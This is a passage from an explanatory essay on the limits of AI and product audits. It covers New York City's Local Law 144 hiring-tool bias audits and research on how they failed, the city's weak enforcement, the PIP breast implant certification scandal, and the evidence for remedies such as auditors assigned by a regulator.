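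The paper reports each decision, so an outsider can disagree with it. But the people who built the system also chose its targets and decided which failures to excuse. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they ran out of time to assess other dimensions that were also medium risk.

The catalogue was useful for finding faults. Without it, the team would have had no reason to label its pictures by age and would not have found the problem with over-70s. But the team could not use it to determine how large a gap is too large, or whether the system complied with the AI Act. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue, which is not a harmonised standard, before the Act. RIOT's software is also biometric, so under the rules described earlier its provider could not currently rely on self-assessment.

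### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

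The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

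For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits in the autumn of 2023, as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

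The 95% figure may include employers who are not breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One company may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see how it weighs the output.

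A missing audit can therefore have an innocent cause, since the employer may use no such tool or may use one in a way that the law does not cover. The employer may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an unfavourable audit. Sometimes the audit is online but nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because the public cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

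Fourteen employers with jobs in New York complied, but the compliance rate depends on how many such employers the law covers. The rate would be 100% if the law covers only those 14 and about 5% if it covers 267, and the count of audits alone can't establish which is correct.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers that avoided the tools altogether. This may protect candidates from a biased tool, but they are then assessed by human recruiters, whom nobody has to audit.

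### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published audits, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

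Employers have a reason not to publish poor audit results. If a company posts a ratio of 0.6 on its website, plaintiffs could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The highest penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a lawsuit can cost far more. If companies publish mainly the good results, the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

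Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since an audit with one ratio below 0.8 can have 29 others at or above it.

The larger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45 / 150 = 30% and the ratio 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 95 / 150 = 63% and the ratio about 1.27. (These figures are invented.)

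Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were split in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which is still high for audits that mostly reported no problem.

Some audits had almost no connection to the tool's actual use. The law allows artificial test data when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit was unlikely to find bias whatever the tool did. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

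For tools that score candidates, the law compares the share of each group above the median score, but employers often select far fewer than half of applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 30 / 70, or 0.43. An audit at the median can therefore miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. The hypothetical loan supplier would make the same mistake if it tested its model at a cut-off the lender never uses.

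Even the basic requirements were often unmet. The date on which the employer first used the tool, which the law says it must disclose, was missing from 86% of the audits. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had an identifiable successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. (Some employers may have stopped using the tool.)

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The department enforcing the law had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the audits' quality, data and methods,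 the auditors' independence, and how employers had published the results.

The department relied mostly on complaints, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department judged potential violations without using its workbook for formal investigations or consulting the city's technology office, although both were available.

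According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very informative from an agency that had barely looked. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

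The 17 findings are potential violations, since no court or agency has ruled on them. But the difference between one and 17 is too large for borderline cases alone to explain. The Comptroller also found that the department had the power to investigate proactively but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no such power.

Enforcement may now improve. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

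### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or in the audit's outcome. But the employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and an auditor known for harsh reports may get less work. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its checks, even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. It may have failed some whose owners did not publish the results, so this does not prove that the auditor was lenient.

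Companies can also benefit from choosing among honest auditors. If the invented loan supplier hires five testing companies and shows its customers only the best report, a poor model can pass by luck, just as it can when the supplier runs ten tests itself and reports only the best one. Customers who see only that report would be badly misled, even though nobody lied.

Narrowing the scope is even easier. The supplier could ask for a certificate that covers only accuracy, or only applicants under 75, and the testing company could do excellent work within those limits. The Austrian researchers narrowed their own assessment because they lacked time and pictures, and a supplier under commercial pressure will also find ordinary reasons to narrow the scope.

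### The PIP breast implants

A narrow assessment can fail even in the medical device industry, which has decades of experience with certification. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade silicone. It had chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality management. The certificates stayed in place for more than a decade, until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

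According to the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the notified body visited PIP eight times in about ten years but never had the implants tested and never examined the company's business records. The patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine such records, but they had to act on any sign that a device might not comply.

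The PIP case is better evidence that audits can be too narrow than that auditors are too lenient. The company deceived its assessor, and a state inspector who announced each visit and looked only at procedures could have missed the fraud too. The management-system auditor described earlier, who checks the signatures on the loan model's releases but never runs the model, is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. An advantage with AI is that an auditor can test thousands of applications cheaply and without damaging the product.

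### Remedies and the evidence for them

Accreditation is the EU's main safeguard. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the national accreditation bodies are non-profit public authorities that both accredit certifiers and monitor them. This oversight, which New York lacks, should exclude auditors who test random numbers. But TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated body throughout the PIP breast implant scandal. Such oversight ensures that an assessor is competent to examine a product, but it is of little use if the assessor's task does not include examining the product.

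Some evidence supports rotating auditors. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international companies. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the inspection. These are correlations, and factories may improve between visits. EU medical device law generally limits a lead auditor to three consecutive years with one manufacturer, and requires surprise visits at which the notified body tests samples. Rotation helps less if the company picks each new auditor, because it can then regularly look for a more lenient one.

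Publishing audit reports in New York allowed researchers to discover the random test data and the missing applicants, but it also gave employers a reason to hide bad results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Requiring auditors to register each audit before they start would also help, because the loan supplier's customers would then see that it had commissioned five tests and published one.

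Liability claims are slow to resolve. The Court of Justice left it largely to national law whether patients could sue PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland, and courts reached different conclusions. A Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. The prospect of paying damages may make assessors more careful, but the case offers little evidence of that, because the possibility of being sued did not lead TÜV Rheinland to test an implant.

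The best evidence is for having a regulator assign the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, report an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

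- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other people repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed all four things together, so it does not show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness, because a second fairness auditor can choose a different metric and honestly reach a different result. Assigning auditors would therefore work best for the loan model if the criteria, such as the 9% limit on wrongful refusals, were already fixed. A financial supervisor could pick the testing company, pay it from a levy on lenders and have a second company repeat one test in five.

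### Weak audits or weak laws

These findings may mean that AI audits are too weak to rely on. Some of New York's audits followed the law and still revealed almost nothing about the tools. The emotion recogniser passed its fairness assessment despite its results for old people. A stricter agency would not help an auditor who does not know the applicants' race. A poor audit may even do harm, because a vendor can cite it as proof that its product is free of bias, and Gerchick and colleagues found vendors doing so.

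The other reading is that the laws and their enforcement were at fault. New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them, set no minimum result, kept no register and hardly checked compliance. Audits were unlikely to work well under those conditions. When the EU's AI Act was only a proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, foresaw some of these problems and asked for verifiable criteria and stronger safeguards on self-assessment. Most Annex III providers will still assess themselves without an outside body. The Gujarat experiment also supports this reading, because audits of the same kind of plant improved greatly once the auditors' incentives changed.

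The second reading explains more of what happened in New York. A better law could forbid most of the faults there, from the random test data to the unpublished reports, and a competent agency could find them. The city could also reduce the gaps in demographic data by requiring employers to ask applicants for it, though it could not make applicants answer. But this does not show that well-designed audits of AI would succeed, because hardly anyone has tried them on a large scale.

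An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would plant a known fault in 100 copies of a system like the loan model, for example by making it misread blank fields on one group's forms. Fifty auditors would work on New York's terms, with the company choosing and paying them and deciding what data to provide. A regulator would assign another 50 and give them fixed criteria, full access and data on repayments. The results below are invented.

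| Faults found by company-chosen auditors | Faults found by assigned auditors | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 | Audits work under a strong mandate |
| 15 of 50 | 17 of 50 | The methods are too weak, whoever hires the auditor |
| 45 of 50 | 46 of 50 | Audits find such faults even on New York's terms, so its problems lie in who gets audited and what gets published |

As a cheaper first step, New York's department could choose 30 tools that employers have already had audited, demand the applicants' data and pay a second auditor to repeat the work. If the second audits mostly agreed with the first, the published ratios would deserve more trust than they get now. If not, the department would at last have specific cases to pursue. Illinois could add repeat audits to its scheme for frontier developers before the first audits begin in 2028.
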